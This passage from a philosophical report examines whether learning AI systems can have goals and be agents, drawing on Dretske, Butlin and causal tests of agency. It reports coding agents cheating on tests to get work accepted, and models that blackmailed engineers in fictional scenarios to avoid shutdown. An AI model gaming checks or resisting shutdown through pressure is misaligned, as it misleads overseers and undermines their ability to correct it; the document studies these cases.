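OpenAI had fixed the parameters of gpt-5.6-luna before the agents ran, and every agent could list, read and write files, run the tests and submit, whether or not it cheated. The kind of limit that Johnson and Verdicchio describe held throughout but made no difference to the cheating. They could still say that people controlled the outcome, because they count the people who set up and run the software as part of the AI system. Vaid's advice supports them to some extent. An organisation could withhold the "accepted" label until code had passed hidden tests, and let honest agents warn the team before then. In the networks,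 such warnings kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. But this control belongs to whoever deploys the agents, and a developer who tested the model on its own would have seen little reason for anyone to use it.

Developers cannot try every setting in advance, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says. It describes tests as proxies for behaviour in settings the company has not examined. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning to decide whether to continue or change a run, and compares test results with what happens in real use. It found that models which often reason about what a test measures respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave best when they have recognised a test. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still of some use.

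Training may be able to make behaviour less dependent on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid's record contained an accepted cheat, so it had evidently found the flaw and did not just lack the skill to exploit it. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may explain part of this, but tested only one of Anthropic's models. Vaid also cites a study with a different set-up, in which Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

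## Can a system that learns come to have goals of its own?

Vaid's coding agents disobeyed their instructions by cheating, but that alone does not show that they wanted to pass the tests. A better argument would explain how a state inside a machine could come to be about something, and guide the machine's behaviour, without anyone having given it that meaning.

Johnson thought that learning changes nothing here, because a program learns the way its programmers arranged. The strongest reply to her draws on the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who wanted to explain how a person's thoughts can move their body.

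### How learning gives an internal state its job

Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the heater came on at that moment. The structuring cause is that somebody connected the thermostat to the heater, which explains why cold turns on the heater instead of the washing machine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske applies the distinction to a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move, but the mouse has this effect only because of the hardware and the programming.

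The structuring causes of these devices include a person with a purpose, so Johnson can say that their directedness comes from that person. Dretske's idea is that learning can also give a system directedness, without such a person. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains the theory with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. At first the bird pecks at all sorts of things, but pecking in that state brings food, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Each new pellet triggers a peck, but the state leads to pecking rather than singing or sleep because it coincided with the presence of pellets while the bird was learning.

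For Dretske, a piece of behaviour is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its surroundings.
2. It learns to produce the behaviour when it is in a state of that type.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The bird's visual state now has the job of indicating red pellets, and Dretske regards it as a simple belief. Having a job makes error possible: if the bird pecks at a red bead, its visual state has failed at the job that learning gave it. *Dretske's Compass* presents an argument that even a compass has original intentionality, because it indicates magnetic north without indicating the habitat of polar bears, even if the two coincide. But in Dretske's strict sense, a sign indicates only what is actually the case, so indication alone, unlike the bird's belief, can never be mistaken.

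Amazon's recruiting tool seems to fit the same account. Some pattern among its parameters responded to words associated with women, and training made that pattern lower the score because it correlated with past rejections. Johnson is right that the tool learned as its programmers arranged, but correlations in the data, not the programmers, determined which state would do which job.

Dretske hesitated to apply this to machines. According to Butlin, he wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must come from learning and what is artificial does not. Yet he also told Daniel Dennett in a letter that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality, provided it was not created with it. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to his paper, suggests that makers could load a machine in advance with states that are bound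 to acquire a particular meaning once the machine is in use. Companies now routinely do something close to this when they train a model once and copy its parameters to thousands of computers. It would be odd to say that only the first copy has states with a function, since the same learning explains what all the copies do.

Ludwig thinks the theory fails even for people. If we learned that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their reasons, although they had no history of learning. The effect of a belief also depends on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may do nothing, hit you or plot your downfall, whereas the bird's visual state leads only to pecking. Ludwig doubts that anything like simple reinforcement could give a state such a flexible role. Training a neural network might do so, because it adjusts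 how each internal state combines with many others to affect many outputs.

Ludwig's most damaging objection is that, on Dretske's account, the bird's state has no job until it already causes pecking. Its job therefore cannot explain why it came to cause pecking, and only the earlier correlation can. This is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted to show that what our thoughts mean affects what we do. It helps Johnson much less, because she needs a designer's mind as the source of a machine's directedness, and the correlation that Ludwig substitutes for meaning does not come from a designer's mind either.

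### A classifier and a game player

A theory on which Amazon's tool performs actions may count too many systems as agents. Butlin raises this objection with the example of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserved that link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet it does not seem to have any goal. It does have a function, but that is not enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and is not an agent.

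Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. DQN received only the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. For each situation s and action a it kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward if it took that action, and after each move it shifted the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

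Suppose a game starts in a hall. The player can take a coin worth 2, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a room with a prize worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let each update move an estimate by half the error. In the first game, the system happens to open the door. The error is 0, so the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. The system then takes the prize, with an error of 10, and the estimate for taking the prize rises to 5. When the system opens the door in a second game, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 2, so from now on the estimate for opening the door is higher, even though opening it earns no points by itself.

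Training selected the door because of what it leads to, which is what Butlin means by sensitivity to instrumental value. AlexNet's training could not do this, because the label specifies the right answer for each picture and AlexNet's own answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it had an effect, the training method would ignore it. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent only if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that meets two conditions. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of steps.

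The proposal excludes some systems that learn from reward. In a bandit problem, a system learns which of several levers gives the most reward, but pulling one does not change the situation it faces next. The imaginary firm's interview screener is in much the same position if the choice of today's candidate has no effect on who applies tomorrow. But if the firm limits it to 20 interviews a month, each one leaves fewer for later applicants, and its training can favour rejecting a fairly good candidate to keep a place open. By this standard, the firm could turn its screener into an agent just by imposing a quota, so the standard is a weak one.

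Butlin's account also makes agency depend on history. A system that learned in the right way is still an agent after its parameters stop changing, because that learning explains its outputs. But if developers record DQN's moves and train a second network to reproduce them by supervised learning, Butlin holds that the mimic is not an agent, even if it plays identically, because its training took no account of the effects of its moves. A person playing against the two programs has no reason to treat them differently. The difference matters only for explaining what they do. If DQN opened a door because of a prize, the mimic opens it because DQN did.

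Butlin connects this history with goals through the theory of biological function. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is what a heart is supposed to do. Learning also preserves features because of their effects, so it can give them functions in the same way. On this view, a goal belongs to the whole system, and the system has one when we can explain what it does by how its outputs tend to contribute to reward over a series of steps. He adds that this is not what we mean when we say a person has a goal in mind.

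Some systems come closer to that. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that ordinary reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Suppose the prize in the game falls from 10 to 1. The system with stored estimates keeps opening the door until enough poor results have lowered them. A planner keeps a record of where each action leads and what each outcome is worth. Once its record shows the new value, it calculates 0.9 for the door and 2 for the coin, and takes the coin in the next game. One entry in its record works like Larry's belief about where he can get a haircut, another works like his desire for one, and together they cause the choice. Butlin requires the system to have learned this record, which rules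 out a program that plans with a map its programmer supplied.

### Prediction first, then reward

A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent by this standard. During training, its next input is more human writing whatever word it predicts, so it cannot learn that its outputs have effects. Butlin notes that people later use such models by feeding each word they produce back in as input. Choosing a word for the sentences it makes possible would then be useful, but the training never rewarded that.

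Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify because the same training run can be described in two ways. If each word counts as an output, each one changes the input for the next. The reward arrives at the end of the reply, so training can favour an opening because of the ending it leads to. If the whole reply counts as the output, there is one choice and one reward, as with the levers. Butlin's remarks on translation programs point towards the second description, since he treats a whole sentence as the output even when the program compares several before settling on one.

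The step-by-step description is more natural when a model reasons before it answers. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada uses a puzzle in which Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin, and the model must say how many sisters Martin has. The model first works out that there are three girls. If training rewards only correct final answers, this step gets no reward of its own. Training preserves it because it leads to the correct answer, as with the opening of the door.

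There is little doubt that models trained by reward on long tasks with tools can come to have goals of their own. A coding model that runs a test receives the result as its next input, and may earn its reward only when the finished program works. Running the test is useful only for what follows. Butlin thinks that a system becomes an agent gradually, as such learning comes to explain more of what it does. If a model ran the tests in 10% of tasks before this training and in 94% afterwards, reward accounts for roughly 84 of every 94 test runs, and the rest may come from habits it picked up from programmers' writing.

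How dangerous a behaviour is is very weak evidence of whether there is a goal behind it. Anthropic's researchers suspected that Claude's blackmail came from fiction about how AIs behave, not from any reward for blackmail. If so, the model was closer to the mimic than to DQN, and on Butlin's account the blackmail did not express a goal acquired through reward. A coding agent that routinely runs its tests would be a better example of a system with goals, although nobody finds that behaviour alarming.

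### Goals without consciousness

None of these arguments involves conscious experience. Powers says explicitly that a computer could act on its own intentional states without being conscious. He imagines a computer that kills a man, Jones. If it represented where Jones stood and that Jones was to be killed, and these representations caused the lethal behaviour in the course of normal operation, we would be tempted to call it a moral agent. If an electrical surge had caused the same behaviour, we would not. The judgement depends on which states caused the death, regardless of whether the computer felt anything.

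Powers gives a book as an example of a thing that has contents without consciousness. This is a poor example for his purpose, because a book's contents come from its author and he wants the computer's contents to be its own. A bacterium is a better one. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, hold that a bacterium has basic agency when it swims towards food, and that basic agency does not require awareness. They are sceptical about present AI, so they have no reason to set a standard that machines can easily meet.

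The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can never act. In her view, forming an intention means endorsing a thought such as "I shall do A", and information about a thing from the outside, however complete, cannot give it the ability to think "I". In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before climbing would lose time he needed to escape. On Davidson's account, he only needs to want safety and believe that climbing will make him safe. The belief must be about the caveman himself, but he need not think of himself as "I".

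Berkich considers the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity a crude example. Mission control chose the destination, and the rovers mapped the ground, compared routes by their slopes and obstacles, and then drove. He admits that it takes further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires, and Dretske and Butlin try to supply it. Their theories leave open whether a goal is the system's own when people set it, as they set the rovers' destination.

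### Goals that someone else set

On Butlin's account, a system's goal is to increase the feedback that its learning process works to increase. For a trained system, that feedback is the reward, which the developers chose. So even if the system really has a goal, a defender of Johnson can say that the goal belongs to the developers. Berkich describes this as the view that a machine has only derived agency, so that whatever it does extends its designer's agency, even when it surprises the designer.

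He thinks the view appeals to people because they have an outdated picture of programming. He recalls a wind-up toy car that followed a route cut as notches into a plastic disc. Whoever cut the notches determined the route. But if the car could sense obstacles and recut its own disc according to whether it was getting nearer to its goal, the notches would contain information that no programmer had. This is a good answer to the claim that every detail of a machine's behaviour comes from its programmer. It doesn't show that the car has a goal of its own, because somebody still decided what would count as getting nearer.

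In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that the agency of AI systems depends on human goals. Her example is software that monitors a user's mental health and learns to recognise warning signs nobody listed in advance. When the signs are unclear, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm, which makes sense only given the designers' aim of getting people to seek help. Popa grants such systems a minimal kind of agency and allows that they may set sub-goals. But the higher goal belongs to the people who designed and approved the system, whereas an animal's goals of survival and reproduction do not come from a research programme.

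The designers' goal, like an artefact's history in general, sets a standard for failure. By that standard, a Mars rover in one of Popa's examples fails when it falls into a hole, because people built it to explore. But the designers' goal explains less about systems that work skilfully towards the wrong thing. The delivery robot described earlier earned its reward at a charging station beside a red door, and it still heads for the door after someone moves the station. Reaching the door is not a sub-goal of charging, since it no longer helps the robot to charge. Popa can say that the robot is failing at its designers' goal, and Butlin can say that it is failing at its own goal, which is reward. But we have to know that the robot is steering towards the door to predict that it will turn left when someone blocks the corridor on the right.

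A goal also probably doesn't stop being a person's own because somebody else had it first. A nurse who joins a hospital takes on its aim of curing patients, and that aim explains what the nurse does even though it came from other people.

Formosa and colleagues would say that a nurse can question the hospital's aims, but present AI systems cannot question their own. They compare these systems to people who grow up under severe oppression, with values imposed on them that they cannot critically revise. The comparison is a good argument that these systems lack moral autonomy, but a poor argument that they lack goals. People raised under oppression do have goals and act on them, which is partly why the oppression is so effective.

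They have a separate argument about basic agency, which needs no reflection. A bacterium continually adjusts what it does in order to survive, while a machine-learning system works within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". They add that language models rely on static data and cannot learn from what happens as they run. This last claim is weaker for models that use tools, since a coding agent may read an error message and try something else, though the change may not outlast the task. The contrast between pre-programmed objectives and the bacterium's survival is also open to question, because natural selection set the bacterium's objective before it existed, and the bacterium cannot exchange it for another.

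### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett uses a story to ask this question about people. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can hibernate until 2401. Your capsule needs power and protection for some 400 years, and you cannot rely on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation might end up in the path of a new road, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans, since you will be asleep. Other people's robots will compete with it for supplies, so it also needs to judge when to cooperate. Despite your best efforts, it may go wrong, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one.

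If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot does not really plan or decide, and its states are about things only because you built it to protect you. Dennett replies that we are in the same position. Richard Dawkins describes animals as survival machines for their genes. We exist because bodies like ours preserved genes like ours, although we can now ignore that purpose and pursue our own. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it was made to serve someone else's interests, ours is derived too, from genes that have no understanding.

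A natural reply is that derived intentionality comes from someone's mind. Genes have no minds, so nothing we owe to them is derived in this sense, but the robot had a designer who thought about what it was for.

The reply preserves the distinction but creates a problem for systems that learn. The delivery robot's developers had charging in mind, but the robot heads for the red door because of a coincidence in its training. Nobody had the door in mind, so if a state's directedness is derived only when it comes from somebody's mind, the robot's directedness towards the door is not derived. The argument from origin is therefore weakest when a system has learned something other than what its developers wanted, which is when people most want to know whose goal it is.

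It does not follow that the robot has original intentionality. Searle could say that, like the thirsty lawn, it only behaves as if it had a goal. Dennett would also reject the conclusion, because he denies that anything has original intentionality, including people. He describes an American vending machine that accepts quarters and is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but if its new owners chose it to accept the Panamanian coin, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means that coin. Dennett thinks that until someone gives the machine a job in Panama, there is no fact about which coin the state means.

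Dretske hoped that a history of learning would settle such questions, but it does not obviously do so for the delivery robot. Throughout training, the state that guided the robot was correlated with both the door and the station, and training strengthened the state's effects because of both correlations. Moving the station shows which one the robot follows now, but we could not have determined from its history alone whether it had learned to find the door or the station.

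### Something to lose

Survival may separate us from trained machines even if origin does not. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a common view of agency as a property of living systems, whose parts work together to give the whole system causal power over itself. (Their own account relies instead on hierarchical structure and control.) A bacterium soon dies if it stops finding food. Its own activity keeps it alive, so there is a plain sense in which failure is bad for the bacterium itself.

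This argument has an advantage over the argument from origin because it concerns how a thing works now. If a laboratory wrote a genome and built a bacterium that fed and divided just as natural ones do, it would have as much to lose as they do. Popa considers synthetic organisms that reproduce and says that the goals of the research project would still explain their offspring. Those goals might explain why the organisms exist, but it is hard to see why they should make starvation matter less to this bacterium than to a natural one.

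Self-preserving behaviour is not enough to show that a system has anything to lose. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at work, with a discount factor of 0.95, and its battery will last three more steps. If it works until the battery dies, its total reward is 1 + 0.95 + 0.90, or 2.85. If it spends those three steps going to charge and can then work indefinitely, the total is 20 × 0.95³, or about 17.1. Training will therefore teach it to look after its battery, purely as a means of making deliveries. A flat battery would stop the rewards but would not destroy the robot, since anyone could charge it a week later. The same caution applies to the models that blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. A model's parameters normally stay on a disk when the program stops, and the company's engineers, rather than the model's own activity, keep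 them there.

A goal does not have to serve survival to be one's own. A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a stranger risks her life, and we still think the goal is hers. Having a stake in survival seems instead to determine whether things can go well or badly for a system. DQN may learn to play a game skilfully to collect points much later, but it is no worse off if it loses, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies.

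## By what test is a system an agent, and where does the agent end?

By Butlin's criterion, a robot that learned from reward is still an agent after its developers stop training it. Other tests give different results, often because they define the system's boundaries differently.

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing bench by either a north or a south aisle. During training, its developers gave it a reward of 1 for each bin that arrived on time and 0 for each late one. When the north aisle was clear, 90% of the bins that went that way arrived on time, compared with 70% by the south aisle. When there was a pallet in the north aisle, only 10% of the bins that went that way arrived on time. The robot learned to go north unless its camera showed a pallet. Before putting it to work, the developers froze its parameters, so nothing that happens in the warehouse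 can change them.

Some months later, the firm lays a new floor in the north aisle. The robot's wheels slip on it, and only 40% of the bins that go north arrive in time. The camera can't detect the difference, so the robot keeps going north. If the developers retrained it on the new floor, it would learn to go south.

### Levels of abstraction

In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for being an agent, none of which requires a mind. The system must be interactive, meaning it changes its state in response to its surroundings; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without such a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which it gets from one state to another.

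Whether a system meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is a choice of features to observe. The warehouse staff can observe where the robot is, what it is carrying and what is in its way. At their level it is interactive, because it turns south when a pallet appears, and autonomous, because an internal timer sends it off to charge. It may also look adaptable. If the day shift starts leaving pallets in the north aisle, the staff might think the robot has learned a new habit. The developers can also observe the parameters, so they know it is following the same rule as before. At their level, the frozen robot is not adaptable and so is not an agent.

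During training, the robot changes its rule for choosing an aisle. But a developer could also count the training program as one of the robot's rules, and that program doesn't change. Johnson took this view of the worm program that learned as its programmer had arranged.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, compare the user's level of abstraction (LoA1) with the designer's (LoA2). They think of an artificial agent as having a table that controls what it does. The agent may be able to modify none, some or all of the table. A user who sees only the behaviour may be unable to tell which, but the designer knows. Grodzinsky and her colleagues argue that, at the designer's level, an artificial agent with an unmodifiable table is distinguishable from a human being and is not a moral agent. The frozen robot has an unmodifiable table. During training the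 table was only partly modifiable, because the robot could not rewrite its reward function.

Johnson and Keith Miller replied to Floridi and Sanders in 2008 that choosing a level of abstraction does not settle whether a computer is a moral agent. They thought levels that hide the designers and users are wrong for questions about agency and responsibility. According to Tollon, they also objected to treating things that function alike as morally alike. A trading program only has to make money and need not model how a broker thinks, so its success at a broker's job does not show that it is morally like a broker.

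Every level leaves something out, however, and even one that includes the developers may omit the people who laid the new floor. The staff's level is adequate for predicting whether the robot will avoid a pallet, but not for explaining why it was built to favour speed. Johnson and Miller's reply therefore works against anyone who infers moral agency from the staff's description, but it does not make that description false. Brey similarly objects that Floridi and Sanders can count artificial agents as moral agents only by dropping the requirement of moral responsibility. He suggests calling a system "quasi-moral" if it can make moral decisions but we cannot sensibly praise or blame it.

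### A refrigerator, an autopilot and three conceptions of agency

*Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) uses Johnson's refrigerator to show that the boundary drawn around an artefact can leave out much of what it depends on. The refrigerator seems to keep food cold on its own, but it works only while she pays her electricity bill and the power company's employees turn up for work, and it has food to keep cold only because lorries supply the shops. It is also a collection of smaller artefacts, such as a motor, vents and shelves. People draw the boundary around the box in the kitchen because they need a word for the thing they buy and move. Similarly, an autopilot flies a plane only in combination with other equipment and people, and calling it an agent draws a boundary around one part of that system.

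The robot also depends on electricity and on staff who put the bins in the expected places, so a punctual delivery isn't due to the robot alone. But human agents don't act in isolation either.

Johnson and Noorman distinguish three conceptions of agency:

- **Causal efficacy.** The artefact has causal agency, always in combination with people.
- **Acting for.** The artefact performs a task on someone's behalf, like the surrogate agents of Johnson and Powers.
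- **Autonomy.** The agent thinks, decides and acts for reasons. Johnson and Noorman reserve this moral autonomy for human beings, and distinguish it from autonomy in the engineering sense.

The robot clearly has causal efficacy, and it acts for the firm, though Johnson and Noorman regard "acting for" as a metaphor when applied to artefacts. A literary agent uses her own judgement in negotiating a contract and can consult her client about what they want from it. Johnson and Noorman say that people let an artefact's behaviour vary only where the variation doesn't matter to them, as when a clock's hands move a few milliseconds too slowly.

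This is true of clocks but less so of learned systems. The firm cares which aisle the robot takes, and the developers left the choice to training because that seemed a better way to find the faster one. The robot still can't discuss its task with anyone. A language-model agent that plans the warehouse's deliveries could ask whether punctuality matters more than avoiding breakages, so the comparison with a literary agent fits it better.

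Tollon accepts causal efficacy and "acting for", but criticises both senses of autonomy. He thinks the moral sense brings in the dispute about free will. He uses an argument by Richard Alterman against the engineering sense. People prepare an AI system in a "getting ready" stage, and it then works by itself in a "running" stage. If an error occurs, they take the system back, fix it and run it again. Its intelligence is therefore a product of both stages, and Tollon concludes that "autonomous" does not successfully describe such systems at the level of their design.

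The slippery floor would put the robot through this cycle, and its punctuality over a year would depend on both people and the machine. But nobody steers it during a shift. A trainee who works alone all afternoon is unsupervised that afternoon, even if someone corrected her work in the morning. The word "autonomous" still describes something, though Tollon's argument shows that we should say what a system does autonomously and for how long.

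Some theorists attribute agency to people and things together. Latour describes artefacts as delegates that take over human tasks, as a traffic light takes over from a police officer. In actor-network theory, the approach associated with him, people, artefacts and nature all count as contributors to an outcome, and none has special status from the start. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that moral agency is an outcome of the interaction between humans and artefacts rather than a property of either. *Towards a post-human intra-actional account of sociomaterial agency (and morality)* goes further than Johnson's account, in which people and things interact, and treats the social and the technical as inseparable from the start. Peterson and Spahn (2010) reject Verbeek's view in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, arguing that artefacts are neutral tools and that bridges and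 bombs can never be even part of a moral agent.

Verbeek's approach is useful for listing what contributed to the late bins, including the floor, the camera, the reward function and the developers. But an important difference is that the developers, unlike the floor, could act differently in response if the robot's choices began to have worse effects.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

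Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

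Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Its decision, D, is to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its position, X, matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility, U, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its chance of cheese if it decides to go right is

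pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is 0.70, against 0.30 if it decides to go left. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes with a second set of variables, called mechanisms. X̃ stands for how position depends on the decision (here, p), Ũ for how utility depends on position (here, q), and D̃ for the mouse's rule for deciding. D̃ changes when Ũ changes, but would not if the mouse's decision had no effect on where it ended up. This shows that the mouse adapts for the sake of its decision's effects. The test can also separate ends from means. If the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a means.

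For the robot, let D be the aisle, X whether the bin arrives in time, and U the reward. The new floor changes X̃, because the share of bins that arrive in time by the north aisle falls from 90% to 40%. The frozen robot's rule, D̃, stays the same, so the frozen robot is not an agent. If we draw the boundary around the robot and its training process together, D̃ changes, because retraining sends the robot south. D̃ would also change if the developers altered Ũ on the old floor by rewarding late bins, since 30% of bins were late by the south aisle and only 10% by the north. The robot together with its training process is therefore an agent.

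Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about trained policies in general, and a similar one about thermostats. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat's designers would have made it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They conclude that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that creates it.

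The agent's boundary may have to extend further. Suppose the firm starts to sell glassware, which breaks when the robot drives fast. The training process can't adapt to this, because the reward depends only on bins arriving on time, so more training would produce more fast driving. The developers can adapt by adding a penalty for breakages. The agent is therefore the robot with its training process when the goal is punctuality, but it has to include the developers when the goal is to keep the glass intact.

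Freezing the parameters does not always stop a system from adapting. Suppose the developers had trained the robot on hundreds of different floors and let it keep a record of recent trips. It might have learned to try the other aisle after three late bins in a row, and it would then switch to the south aisle with its parameters frozen. The policy has changed if "policy" means the robot's rule for a single trip, but not if it means the rule for using the record. Kenton and colleagues' explanation of the mouse fits the first meaning, because they imagine the mouse adapting to what happened in earlier rounds. A language-model agent with frozen parameters can adapt too, because a message about the slippery floor may be enough to make it send bins south.

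*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test because Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The algorithm is also theoretical and hard to apply in practice. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the robot's diagram left out the reward, for example, the punctual arrival of bins would appear to be the robot's ultimate goal.

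The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different goals, because the critic does best by making accurate estimates and the actor by following them, while a coarser diagram contains only one agent. The algorithm also treats a person and a robot with exactly the same goal as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error to be fixed. If a manager and the robot both had the sole goal of getting bins to arrive on time, we could not use the algorithm to determine which of them had chosen the aisle.

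### What did it intend?

A related test identifies which effects of an action were the reason for it. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so growth is what she intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) generalise this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, where an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. They distinguish this intention, with which someone acts, from an intention for the future, such as Bratman's commitments. Their definition doesn't require the undetermined choice that Johnson thought an intending to act needs.

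The central condition of their formal definition is

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with Y fixed as under π in the circumstances W].

Here π is the agent's policy and π̂ is an alternative it could have followed. E is the average over everything left to chance, and ΣU is total utility. The left side is the total utility the agent expects from π. The right side is what it would expect from π̂ if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y were guaranteed to turn out as they would under π. The definition uses the smallest Y and W that satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

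On the old floor, with no pallet, the robot's policy of going north is worth 0.9 per bin and going south is worth 0.7. If bins that went south were guaranteed to arrive in time exactly when they would have by the north aisle, going south would also be worth 0.9. The condition holds, so the robot intended the bins to arrive in time. Suppose the robot also sets off an automatic light in the north aisle. Guaranteeing that the light comes on when the robot goes south would leave the value of going south at 0.7, so lighting the aisle was a side effect.

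This version of the test requires us to know the agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed as under π in the circumstances W).

M is a model of the world, and Γ gives the policy the system would adopt in any version of that world. If guaranteeing an outcome would change the policy, the system intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions of intention agree for an agent that always finds the best policy and switches policy only when it gains by switching.

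If we apply this strictly, the frozen robot intends nothing, because Γ gives the same policy in every world. Ward and colleagues apply it more loosely to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there. Another program had trained with the coin in various places, and it changed its route to collect the coin. Ward and colleagues conclude that this second program intended to get the coin.

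By this looser standard, our robot intends to deliver a bin if it stays where it is when it sees the bin already on the packing bench. But then a thermostat also intends to warm the room, because it leaves the heater off when the sun has already warmed it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

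They also tried the behavioural test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

Another case shows how the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, but the test, applied naively, implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. In a conversation, it is hard to guarantee an outcome without also giving the model new information.

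### Is there a right place to draw the line?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid choices like these. They start from four conditions that they take from earlier work. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. Whether something meets each condition depends, they argue, on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame:

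1. The boundary decides what is inside the agent. A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
2. A reference object, such as a set of causal variables, decides where an action comes from. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' admission that their results depend on the variables chosen.
3. A principle decides which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.
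4. A further choice decides which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is pursuing anything. A result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a system's reward function from its behaviour, supports this. If every outcome is worth 0, every policy is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward function. The observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

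The robot illustrates the fourth point. It goes south when it sees a pallet, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adapting. But it always responds to the same image in the same way, so it doesn't adapt if adapting means changing how it responds to a given image.

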